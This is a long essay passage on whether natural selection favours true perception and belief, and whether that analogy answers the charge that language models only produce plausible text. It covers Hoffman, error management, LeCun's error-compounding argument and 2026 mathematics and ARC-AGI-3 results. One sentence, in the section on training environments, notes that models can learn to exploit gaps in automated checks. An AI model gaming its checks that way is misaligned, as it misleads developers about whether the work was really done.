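| 1 | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Smell A most probably comes from food 2 and smell B from food 3. The Truth organism compares the values of those two foods, 4 and 3, and picks A. But smell B has a one in five chance of coming from food 1, which is worth 20, so B is worth 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 6.6 on average, while A is worth 5. The Fitness-only organism picks B and does better.

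If the two organisms have the same options, the Truth organism can never do better on average, because Fitness-only picks the highest average by definition. The theorem adds that, over all possible fitness functions and all possible frequencies of world states, the probability that Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction is at least

(n − 3)/(n − 1)

where n is the number of different sensations. This is 1/3 for four sensations and about 98% for a hundred. Prakash and colleagues say that the result also holds when the fitness values change over time, because at any moment they are the same for both organisms.

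The draft's proof of this bound is doubtful. The estimate used for the probability that both organisms prefer the same sensation is 2/(n − 1), which equals 2 when there are two sensations, although a probability can't exceed 1. The proof also assumes that the organisms' preferences are unrelated, even though both depend on the same fitness values. The phrase "over all possible fitness functions" has no definite meaning without a probability distribution over those functions.

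A more serious problem is that the Fitness-only organism does better because it uses everything the sensation indicates about the world, while the Truth organism keeps one best guess and discards the rest. A homeowner who buys fire insurance thinks the house probably won't burn down. Buying it is consistent with caring about the truth, because it reflects a correct view of a small risk. An organism wouldn't need to calculate these probabilities itself, since selection could build in a liking for smell B. Both organisms also have identical senses, so the theorem can't show that accurate senses lose to inaccurate ones.

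In the abstract of the published version, also called *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, the result depends on the assumption that perception involves inferring states of the objective world. Hoffman and his colleagues hope to discredit that assumption, but someone who accepts it can add that animals act on probabilities and payoffs as well as on best guesses.

### One need or many

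Hoffman's group compared different senses in computer simulations, and a simple example shows why useful ones can win. Suppose the amount of some resource in a territory is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only amounts between 25 and 75 are good for the organism, because too little or too much does harm. The organism must choose between two territories, but it can distinguish only two categories.

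If an organism choosing between two territories sees only whether the amount in each is above or below 50, it learns something true but not useful. Half of each category is good, so it finds a good territory half the time. If it sees only "good" or "bad", it can't tell 10 from 90, but it fails only when both territories are bad, so it finds a good one three quarters of the time.

The organism might also have a second need that only amounts above 50 satisfy. Seeing whether an amount is "good or bad" for the first need doesn't help with the second, because half of each category lies above 50. To see the payoffs for both needs, the organism has to distinguish four categories.

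| Amount | First need | Second need |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | not met | not met |
| 25–50 | met | not met |
| 50–75 | met | met |
| 75–100 | not met | met |

These are exactly the four quarters of the true quantity. An organism that evolved to see only payoffs would end up distinguishing amounts of the resource, and 10 and 90 would no longer look the same to it.

If the organism can still see only two categories, adding needs can also change which two are best. Suppose it has a third need that only amounts above 60 can meet. The table shows the chance of finding a suitable territory for each need.

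| What the organism sees | First need (25–75) | Second need (above 50) | Third need (above 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below or above 50 | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Inside or outside 25–75 | 75% | 50% | 45% |
| The four quarters | 75% | 75% | 62.5% |

With only the first two needs, occurring equally often, the two-category systems both average 62.5%. With all three needs, the system that sees "below or above 50" averages 61.7%, compared with 56.7% for the other.

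Manolo Martínez argued in 2019 that using the same perception for several purposes can drive it towards the truth. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, tested a similar idea by simulating evolution. Their organisms saw each of 11 possible amounts of a resource as either red or green. Berke and colleagues called a perceptual system veridical if one colour covered all the lower amounts and the other all the higher ones. Each organism made 100 choices, and organisms that earned more had more offspring, with occasional mutations.

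They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of possible tasks. A task was a rule for what each amount was worth. With one task, a veridical system was the most common at the end of only 8% of simulations, much as Hoffman's group had found. That share rose to 12% with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. With 2,000 tasks, 82% of all the organisms split the 11 amounts as evenly as possible, into five and six.

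The simulated organisms always knew which task they faced, but they couldn't change what they saw to suit it. If they could have, they might have evolved a different interface for each task. Berke and colleagues argue that human vision is similarly inflexible. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, one line still looks longer after you have measured both and found them equal. How far this holds for perception in general is controversial, so they say their conclusion depends on perception being inflexible.

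The result also depends on the kind of task. In every task, the value of the resource rose to a single peak and then fell, so neighbouring amounts usually had similar values. If the valuable amounts had been scattered at random, say 3, 7 and 10, there would have been no reason for the colours to follow the true order, however many tasks there were. But many things in nature, such as heat, distance and salt, have effects that change gradually with their amount.

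Even so, an organism with many needs still represents only part of the truth. In the worked example with two needs, the organism can't distinguish 26 from 49, because nothing it needs depends on the difference. It also doesn't have to represent the order of the quarters, because four unrelated labels would do. Similarly, violet looks closer to red than green does to humans, although violet and red are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. People also can't see the ultraviolet markings on flowers that guide bees.

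Berke and colleagues' simulations don't refute Hoffman's claim about space and time, because they assume a world with an ordered quantity in it and test whether organisms would come to perceive that order. Hoffman doubts that the real world has the structure we perceive. This doubt creates a problem for his own argument, since the evidence for evolution comes from observing fossils and living things in space and time. He can reply that he needs only the abstract logic of selection, but then he has to explain why that logic should apply to a world we know nothing else about.

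### When selection favours mistakes

Selection can favour frequent errors when one kind of error does much more harm than another. Psychologists call this error management. Suppose an animal hears 1,000 rustles in the grass, of which 10 come from predators. Running away reduces its fitness by 1 unit, and failing to run from a predator reduces it by 1,000.

| | Jumpy animal | Calm animal |
|---|---|---|
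| Runs from a predator | 99% of the time | 80% of the time |
| Runs from a harmless rustle | 10% of the time | 1% of the time |
| Mistakes in 1,000 rustles | about 99 | about 12 |
| Total cost | about 209 | about 2,018 |

The jumpy animal makes eight times as many mistakes, but they do about a tenth as much harm in total. When it runs, there is no predator 91% of the time. But it is about ten times as likely to run when there is a predator as when there is only a harmless rustle, so its behaviour depends on the facts. Fitelson and Sober distinguish how often a creature believes something when it is true from how often its beliefs are true. Selection has favoured the first at the expense of the second.

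Running away also doesn't require a false belief. An animal that thought "there is a small chance of a predator" would be right, and would run just as often. In "The Evolution of Misbelief" (2009), Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett therefore looked only for false beliefs that were useful in themselves, excluding cautious policies and harmless by-products of a mind that usually works well. Of the candidates they examined, only positive illusions qualified, such as people's tendency to overrate their own abilities. A cautious policy can't replace these beliefs, because the benefit, such as greater persistence, comes from holding them.

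A contributor to Leiter Reports (2019), a philosophy blog, gives two more examples, both from perception. The contributor recalls Christopher Peacocke's imaginary prey animal, which survives because it sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away. The contributor also mentions that Adrienne Prettyman has described real cases in which human vision systematically distorts space, and that this helps us tell things apart. If the distortion is consistent, such vision still tracks the facts, like the clock that is always ten minutes fast.

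### Which beliefs does an evolutionary origin support?

The philosophers of biology Paul Griffiths and John Wilkins deny that truth and fitness are rival explanations. Wings evolved because birds could fly with them, and flying helped birds leave descendants. Similarly, a capacity for belief may have raised fitness because the beliefs were true. For each subject, Griffiths and Wilkins ask whether the truth of our beliefs helps explain why holding them raised fitness. They call such a link a Milvian bridge, after the battle of 312 that Constantine supposedly won with the help of the Christian God. If the story were true, the truth of Christianity would help explain why believing in it helped Constantine win.

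Truth and usefulness are closely linked for beliefs about everyday objects. Being right about where the river was, or whether a tiger was near, helped our ancestors. This gives us reason to trust beliefs about medium-sized things at ordinary distances, at the level of detail that affected their lives. It doesn't show that objects are just as they look. People are often wrong about motion, for example, and many expect a stone dropped by a runner to fall straight down.

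Evolution gives no such direct support to scientific beliefs, because being right about atoms didn't help our ancestors have more children. But people can use everyday beliefs to test the methods that lead to scientific ones. In 1609, Galileo showed Venetian senators that his telescope revealed ships hours before anyone could see them with the naked eye. When the ships came closer, the senators could confirm with their own eyes what the telescope had shown, which gave people some reason to trust it when Galileo pointed it at Jupiter. Some rules of reasoning also apply far beyond the situations in which they evolved. Fitelson and Sober's example is *modus ponens*, the inference from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B", which may be as useful for avoiding tigers as for quantum physics.

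Moral beliefs are a harder case. Selection can explain why people feel that they ought to care for their children and return favours, since groups and families that did so left more descendants. This explanation works whether or not there are moral facts independent of human attitudes. Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. If moral facts are independent of us, it would be a coincidence if evolution had led us to them. But if morality concerns what allows people to live well together, our ancestors had plenty of experience of what works, and the evolutionary explanation gives us much less reason to doubt our moral beliefs.

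Religious beliefs face a similar difficulty. If people tend to believe in gods because the belief held groups together, or because it was safer to suspect an unseen agent behind every noise, the tendency would exist whether or not there were gods. The fact that the belief is widespread would then not be evidence that it is true. This doesn't show that the belief is false or affect arguments for God that start from evidence.

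Evolving Thoughts' *Plantinga's EAAN revisited* examines a version of Plantinga's evolutionary argument against naturalism that concerns only metaphysical beliefs. This version is more plausible than the original, because there is little reason to think that selection made people good at metaphysics, and naturalism is a metaphysical belief. The same doubt applies to theism, which is also a metaphysical belief. A naturalist who rejects God for lack of evidence, as one might reject a hypothesis in science, relies less on that doubtful ability than someone who claims to see directly that the universe must, or can't, have a creator.

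## Does the comparison with evolution answer the charge against language models?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argues in a February 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten that critics confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. He points out that natural selection favoured human ancestors for leaving descendants, yet it produced people who can do algebra. By the same reasoning, training a model to predict text might produce something that does more than predict text.

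### What a training objective explains

The genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, and even a larger one couldn't contain her mother's face or the words of her native language. Evolution therefore gave people ways to learn. According to Alexander, AI companies had a similar problem, because writing down everything a model should know was impractical, and they solved it with next-token prediction.

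A pupil solving an equation remembers the order of operations and carries the one. She doesn't think about having children, or even about getting good grades, a good job and enough money to live on. Reproduction helps to explain why she has a brain that can do this, but it plays no part in how she gets from the question to the answer. Alexander thinks the same is true of next-token prediction. It explains how a model's parameters got their values, but to find out how the model reaches an answer, researchers have to examine the model at work, as Gurnee and colleagues did for line breaks.

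A commenter on the essay at Astral Codex Ten shows how prediction can lead to calculation. Suppose someone trains a new network only on written sums and scores it only on predicting the first digit after the equals sign. The answer to 899 + 100 starts with 9, and the answer to 899 + 101 starts with 1, so even the first digit of an answer can depend on the last digit of the question. Since the network can't memorise billions of sums, it has to do something equivalent to carrying to keep its loss low. The same would hold if the trainers replaced every digit with a letter from an unfamiliar alphabet. But networks trained this way often fail on numbers much longer than those in their training data, so the commenter goes too far in concluding that the network could then add any numbers.

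Another commenter points out that reinforcement learning alone could in principle arrive at the same parameters as next-token prediction. Two models with the same parameters would give the same answers, so it would be odd to say that one reasons while the other only guesses words. Their different training histories couldn't affect how often their answers are correct, though a philosopher might still hold that those histories affect what the models' internal states mean.

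### Taste buds and termites

Alexander's reply draws on an older idea from evolutionary psychology. The LessWrong Wiki page *Adaptation executors* quotes John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who wrote that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Selection can only preserve traits that worked for an animal's ancestors, not adjust the animal's behaviour to suit a particular situation. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, made the distinction well known among people interested in AI, using taste buds as an example. Taste buds still reward sugar and fat because those were scarce when taste buds evolved. If they maximised fitness instead, someone who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious.

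In an earlier passage, repeated in Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Alexander applies the idea to the division of labour between evolution and the brain. Evolution gave him hunger, and he worked out for himself that he could satisfy it by opening his fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese.

Yudkowsky's distinction helps Alexander, because it separates what selection rewarded from what the organism does. But it also implies that a trait that helped in one environment can do harm in another, as a taste for sugar does in a supermarket. Similarly, a habit that helped a model predict text may produce falsehoods when someone asks the model a question. The comparison with evolution therefore gives no general reason to expect a model's answers to be correct.

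The philosopher Daniel Dennett said that evolution produces "competence without comprehension". Termites build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of one, and a computer can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett thought that human comprehension was built from many such competences and that it comes in degrees. If he was right, a critic can't show that a system lacks understanding just by pointing out that its parts don't understand. Competence isn't enough for a defender to infer understanding either, because termites build their mounds without understanding them.

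### What the reply proves

The charge against language models infers what a trained model does from what its training rewards. But a system selected for one thing can sometimes do others: evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, and they can do arithmetic. The comparison with evolution therefore answers this step of the charge, regardless of how similar brains and language models are.

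The comparison with evolution doesn't show that any particular model reasons or tracks the truth. Evolution produced both mathematicians and tapeworms by the same standard of success. Another Astral Codex Ten commenter uses this point against Alexander, with an analogy about a man who wants a parrot to give a speech at his wedding because parrots can talk and breeders are producing better talkers in every generation. The man has noticed that parrots and people both produce speech, but not how differently they came to do it. In people, speech is connected to thought. The commenter is 90% confident that language models resemble the parrot in this respect.

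The wedding example can't establish that the models are like the parrot, because it assumes that they are. But it does show why the comparison with evolution leaves the question open. Someone who knew only that natural selection favours reproduction couldn't tell whether a given animal could do algebra. Likewise, we can't tell how a network predicts just from knowing that it predicts well. The network that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly, for example, did not use the law of gravitation in a new task.

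The comparison with evolution does not answer a more modest version of the charge at all. One commenter argues that, to predict whether a language model's court cases, links and citations exist, it is better to assume that the model is producing text that "might plausibly have occurred in its training corpus" than that it is answering truthfully. He doesn't claim that there is anything a language model can't do. His advice is good for citations but bad for sums, where assuming that the model calculates will usually predict its answer better. One can test which assumption works better for each subject.

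### Does the brain also learn by prediction?

Alexander admits that the comparison with reproduction is slightly off. Evolution is the outermost process that shaped people, and its counterpart for a model is the company that designs it to make money. Next-token prediction operates one level down, where a system learns. Its closer human parallel is *predictive coding*, the theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory signals, compares its predictions with the signals that arrive, and changes its connections to reduce the errors.

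For example, anyone who meets a tiger will predict the next few seconds better if they know that tigers pounce. Alexander says that children learn addition partly through prediction, because they can predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is" only by adding correctly. He calls this account oversimplified but basically true.

The mathematics of the two kinds of learning is similar. In the usual version of predictive coding, the brain predicts that a signal will be close to some value μ, with a typical error of σ. If the errors follow a bell curve and the signal turns out to be x, the negative logarithm of the probability that the brain had given it is

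−ln p(x) = (x − μ)²/(2σ²) + ln(σ√(2π))

The left-hand side is the quantity that a language model's training reduces, but for a signal instead of a token. If σ is fixed, only the first term can change, so making x more probable means reducing the prediction's squared error.

Several commenters at Astral Codex Ten object that Alexander makes prediction too central to the brain. One calls prediction "a tool the brain uses sometimes" and says that brains also learn in ways that don't involve it. People predict in order to choose an action, whereas a language model's output is a sample from its predictions. Another commenter says that someone in a dark room with only plain oatmeal to eat could predict their sensations almost perfectly, but most people would find it torture.

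These are strong objections to Alexander's claim that people are predictors on the same level as language models. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain predictive coding explains, and even its supporters don't usually think that people act by sampling from their predictions. But the objections don't affect his main argument, which requires only one case where a process selected for one thing and produced another. Evolution is such a case, because it selected for reproduction and produced people who can do arithmetic.

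### The same comparison, the opposite conclusion

The linguists van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), go further than Alexander and say that training a language model is a kind of evolution. The model's parameters start out random, and each adjustment acts as a small mutation. The environment is an unchanging archive of text, and what survives is whatever predicts it well. RLHF adds a second filter, which they compare to sexual selection. They cite an estimate that a person would need about 2,855 years of continuous reading to get through the training text of GPT-3. (This matches 300 billion tokens at 200 a minute, day and night.)

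Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro are defending Noam Chomsky's theory that children are born with a capacity for grammar. Dutch speakers can shorten *dat is* ("that is") in "that is good" but not in "I know what that is", and English speakers likewise never say "I know what that's". No parent teaches this rule. Some researchers argue that if a language model can learn such rules from text, children could too, without innate grammar. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro answer that a model's training corresponds to the evolution of the species, not to one person's childhood, so it isn't evidence of how children acquire language.

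They use Dennett's classification of creatures by how they improve. *Darwinian* creatures have fixed behaviour, which only selection over generations can change. *Skinnerian* creatures try things out and repeat what brings a reward. *Popperian* creatures test actions in their imagination first, and *Gregorian* creatures use tools made by others, above all language. They classify language models as Darwinian and conclude that the models reflect the statistical structure of human thought but are not "minds that think as we do".

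The classification fits pretraining better than the training that follows. Reinforcement learning closely matches their description of Skinnerian learning, because it makes a model's successful attempts more probable. Pretraining doesn't fit the first group perfectly either, because they define evolution as blind variation and selection over populations, while pretraining adjusts a single set of parameters and calculates which way to move each one. The robots that Balaam evolved by random changes fit much better.

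Their conclusion also depends partly on the inference that Alexander criticizes. They say that models lack real intentions because their only "goal" is to predict text. By that standard, people's only goal would be to leave descendants. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro argue that the two cases differ because intentions help an animal survive in a physical world. But most text comes from people with intentions, and a model might predict it better by representing what they want or by planning how a sentence should continue. The prediction objective can't settle whether the model has anything like intentions of its own.

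### Where the comparison is weaker

Even if evolution and language model training can both produce more than they select for, they may not be equally likely to produce minds that track the truth. Three differences between them matter most, and some later training reduces these differences.

| | Animal | Base model in pretraining | Model trained with tests and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it receives | Signals from its surroundings | Text, mostly by people | Text, program output and error messages |
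| What an error costs | Anything from nothing to its life | Higher loss, but only where the text differs | Lost reward, if the check catches it |
| Do its actions affect what it receives next? | Yes | No | Yes, within the training environment |

A real parrot has an advantage over a language model in its contact with the world. In *What Kinds of Conversations Can You Have With a Parrot?*, Mawhorter (2026) argues that a parrot understands the word "cracker" because it knows what the word refers to. It has eaten crackers, while a base model has only read about them. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten compares a model discussing corporal punishment to a recluse writing a space opera with taverns and battles taken entirely from other people's books.

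Alexander answers in the comments that people don't have direct contact with the world either. Vision could be described as a grid of coloured pixels, and it isn't obvious why pixels should count as real experience if text doesn't. Another commenter replies that light from an object causes the image on the retina, and that this image is a far more faithful record than a written description. Others point out that text depends on the world too, because people would have written very different things if the world had been different.

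People leave things out and make mistakes when they write, and a model that has only their text will repeat many of these omissions and errors. One commenter complains that when asked for a recipe as a commercial bakery would make it, models give the version for home cooks. This is one user's experience, but it is what we would expect if most recipes online are for home cooks. A person in the bakery would see which ingredients the bakers use, even if no one had written them down.

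*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having two levels. A fast process learns from a signal that may be misleading, and a slow one removes the results that fail in reality, for example through death or bankruptcy. An animal can learn something false, but if the mistake is serious enough, the animal won't live to pass on its way of learning.

Pretraining has nothing like this. Suppose 90% of the passages about a poisonous mushroom call it edible. A forager who believes them may die. But unless the passages contain other clues, a model gets its lowest loss by giving "edible" a probability of 90%, as in the Great Wall example.

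A defender can answer that much of evolution's correction of false beliefs reaches the model indirectly, through the text it learns from. People who believe that a deadly mushroom is edible are less likely to live to write about it, and others learn from their deaths. Evolution also corrects only beliefs that affect survival, so it does not correct the belief that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. And companies can go bankrupt if their models are wrong too often. But customers can punish only the errors they notice, so a model whose falsehoods are convincing could do well in the market. Pretraining does differ from evolution here, most of all for errors that are common in what people write but would harm a person who acted on them.

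An animal can learn what causes what by doing something and seeing what happens. An Astral Codex Ten commenter compares this to a controlled trial, and pretraining to an observational study. Someone who only watches the street will notice that umbrellas and rain go together, but opening an umbrella on a dry day shows that umbrellas don't cause rain. A model can't try anything like this during pretraining, because the next token is already in the text and stays the same whatever the model predicts.

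Other commenters connect this with *active inference*, Karl Friston's theory that brains reduce their prediction errors by acting as well as by learning. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can correct the expectation or put on a coat. One of the commenters writes that a language model, by comparison, can only "passively predict into the void".

The best reply is that text contains the results of other people's experiments. A model can learn from medical reports that lemons cure scurvy without running a trial. But it can't choose an experiment to resolve its own uncertainty, and it may need one that no author has reported.

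Another commenter's objection is that a language model trained on data with all grammatical language removed would never invent a grammatical language, because it would only reproduce the kind of data it had seen. Groups of people who had never encountered a grammatical language have created one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with their sign language. Alexander replies that the children had plenty of other experience to build on. The commenter's prediction is plausible, but nobody seems to have trained such a model to test it. The children also had something to tell each other and could see whether others had understood, which pretraining doesn't provide.

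### When the environment answers back

Training in working environments reduces all three differences. As one commenter at Astral Codex Ten notes, developers train the latest coding models by rewarding them for achieving objectives. A model might run a program, get an error message, change a line and run it again. The message depends on what the program did, not on what anyone wrote about it. If the model is wrong about how a function works, the program may fail and earn no reward. The model's choices also determine what it sees next, unlike in pretraining.

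Another commenter doubts that this changes much. He reports a "folk theorem" (a result that people in a field accept without a published proof) that reinforcement learning can achieve about the same as further training on carefully chosen text, so the model is still a next-token predictor. Even if he is right, somebody would have to choose text that favours the attempts that worked to get the same effect, and the information about which attempts worked would still come from the tests.

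These environments are much narrower than the one in which animals evolved. Most consist of software, where a computer can easily check the result, and models can learn to exploit gaps in the checks. Training a model to repair programs corrects many of its false beliefs about programs, but far fewer of its false beliefs about mushrooms.

### Does the charge undermine human reasoning too?

Evolution, like the training of language models, selected for what works. If such selection makes a model right only by accident, as some critics argue, then the same is true of people, including those critics.

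Few people on either side accept that conclusion. Accepting it would leave critics with no reason to trust the reasoning behind the charge, and defenders with no reason to trust the experiments on language models. Even Plantinga, who argues that unguided evolution would give us no reason to trust our faculties, concludes that we should give up naturalism rather than reasoning. Hoffman's doubts are about perception, and he uses logic and mathematics to argue for them.

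Most critics would say that truth mattered to our ancestors' survival. The philosopher Stephen Stich is associated with the objection that evolution selects for survival, not truth. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten answers that mental representations usually help an animal survive by tracking the truth. Griffiths and Wilkins make the same point, which holds best for everyday things such as rivers and tigers.

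But critics who give this answer have accepted that selection for something other than truth can still favour truth when truth helps to achieve it. So they can't rule out the same for language models just by pointing to the training objective. They have to show that truth doesn't help a model predict text or pass tests on the subject in question. That is easy to show for the birthday of someone who appears once in the training text, but truth does help when the subject is the sum of two large numbers.

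## What does the dispute imply for general intelligence?

The charge concludes that a system whose answers only look right cannot be, or become, generally intelligent. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, but there is no agreed test for it. The science writer George Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term's meaning has shifted since the days when only technical papers used it. Whether the conclusion follows depends on which meaning one chooses.

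### Performance, learning or inner process

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that answers an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of chess. They gave an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no method finds the shortest program in every case. The formula has no term for how the agent chooses its actions, so the score depends only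 on the rewards those actions earn.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that developers can raise a system's performance on any particular task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He instead defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what the system already knew and how much it had practised. If two beginners reach the same level at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000, the first is more intelligent by this measure. ARC Prize, the organisation that develops the tests Chollet started, similarly defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

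Other philosophers judge a system by what happens inside it. In 1980, John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for answering one string of Chinese symbols with another. People outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Block's lookup machine supports the more modest conclusion that some ways of producing sensible replies involve no intelligence.

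If general intelligence means performance or efficient learning, the claim that a system's answers "only look right" matters only if it implies that the system will fail somewhere. If general intelligence means having the right inner process, a critic can accept every success and still deny that the system is intelligent, but has then given no reason to expect it to fail at anything.

Bender rejects general intelligence as a research goal, and she didn't mean "stochastic parrot" as a prediction of what language models would be unable to do. People who predict failure need an argument based on more than the training objective, as the comparison with evolution shows. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has offered a mathematical one.

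### Do small errors make long answers hopeless?

PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reproduces the argument from LeCun's slides. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token independently has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong (e = 0.01), a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 1,000-token answer has about a 0.004% chance. Better training doesn't help much, because halving e only doubles the length of answer a model can produce with the same chance of being right.

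In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Brando Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but doubts that real systems meet its two conditions, which are that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them.

A model's chance of completing a long task depends heavily on how many of its own errors it catches and repairs. If it makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs 99% of those errors, only one step in 10,000 does lasting damage, and a run of 1,000 steps succeeds about 90% of the time. If it repairs only 90% of them, the run succeeds about 37% of the time.

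The assumption that errors are independent matters just as much. A model could make no errors on nine out of ten 1,000-step tasks and get a tenth of the steps wrong on the other. Its overall error rate would be 1% per step, but it would still complete 90% of the tasks. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

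Another argument for LeCun's view is that errors make further errors more likely. A contributor to the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* describes a GPT model that makes a kind of mistake never found in chess books. The model then continues as if the mistake had been correct, and its moves soon become nonsense. The contributor thinks fixing this would require a huge collection of models' mistakes with human-written corrections.

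Reinforcement learning provides something like this without human writers. During training, a model often has to continue from its own mistakes and is rewarded only if it recovers. Even before such training became common, models could sometimes revise an interpretation partway through an answer, as *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out.

How much current models correct themselves depends on the task and their tools, so no single repair rate would describe them. But some of their successful runs are far too long to fit LeCun's example. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked for 15 hours on an unsolved mathematical problem and produced a valid proof. It solved the problem in all six attempts. A model with an unrepaired error in every hundred tokens would have had practically no chance of succeeding even once. However, Astra could run Lean as it worked, so it didn't have to find all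 its mistakes unaided.

### Do the models fail on new problems?

Critics often infer that a system which recombines patterns from its training text must fail on really new problems. Several results from 2026 are relevant to this inference.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But the people who wrote the problems knew the answers, so the training text may well have included the methods needed.

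ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn in unfamiliar surroundings. Each environment is a small turn-based game with no instructions, and the player must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of them. Astra's score depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model saves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

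The lower score therefore partly reflects what the model could remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. People don't forget their reasoning after every move, so the second harness seems fair to the model. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, which also treats all companies' models alike.

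Before releasing the test, ARC Prize expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. It recorded the rules and positions in a compact shorthand of its own. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game and then compared its program's predictions with what happened.

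These notes are relevant to two objections. Cal Newport, in *When it Comes to AI*, points out that a language model's network doesn't change after training, and concludes that it has no updatable model of its world. Astra's network was indeed fixed, but the notes changed as Astra played, and it used them as such a model. Gary Marcus, who thinks that reasoning requires explicit symbols and rules, could find some support in the shorthand. But Astra devised the symbols itself, whereas Marcus expected that developers would have to build in the symbols and rules.

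The result is less conclusive by Chollet's own definition, which also takes earlier experience into account. The action count covers only what Astra needed within a game, not its earlier training on more text than anyone could read. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and says that the games, with their fixed rules and definite goals, lack the complexity of the real world.

Unsolved problems are a stricter test of novelty because a model can't have memorised their solutions. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a test using 68 problems associated with Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose problems that he considered important and difficult. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a proof or disproof that Lean would accept. Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol,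 GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, at a total cost of over $220,000. Astra solved two problems every time it tried and three others in between a third and a half of its attempts. It failed in all 172 attempts at the rest. If errors built up at a constant rate, we would expect success rates to vary more gradually across problems, so the difficulty seems to be whether the model can find the key idea at all.

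The 66 failures out of 68 are not evidence of parroting, because mathematicians had failed on these problems too. Requiring a Lean proof also made the test harder. OpenAI's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines to express in Lean. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release.

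The most striking result came the next month, on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that no human could check it all. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the formal statement and the proof were correct. The communities had used two independent tools to compare the statement with the standard one, and had run the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages.

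The Clay Mathematics Institute had not recognised the solution by late November, according to Inc. Russia. It is also unclear how much of the work was Claude's. In Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which implies he contributed a good deal before that.

The length of the proof shows that errors don't have to accumulate when something catches them. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an unrepaired error, a proof of 17 million lines would be valid about once in 24 million tries. The claim that models trained on text must fail on new problems is also no longer tenable, at least in mathematics, where Lean can catch errors.

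### Research questions without an answer key

Lean can't determine whether a theorem is interesting or even new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions that mathematicians had already published (SiliconANGLE, 2026). VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that even in November's results, people set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and interpreted the output.

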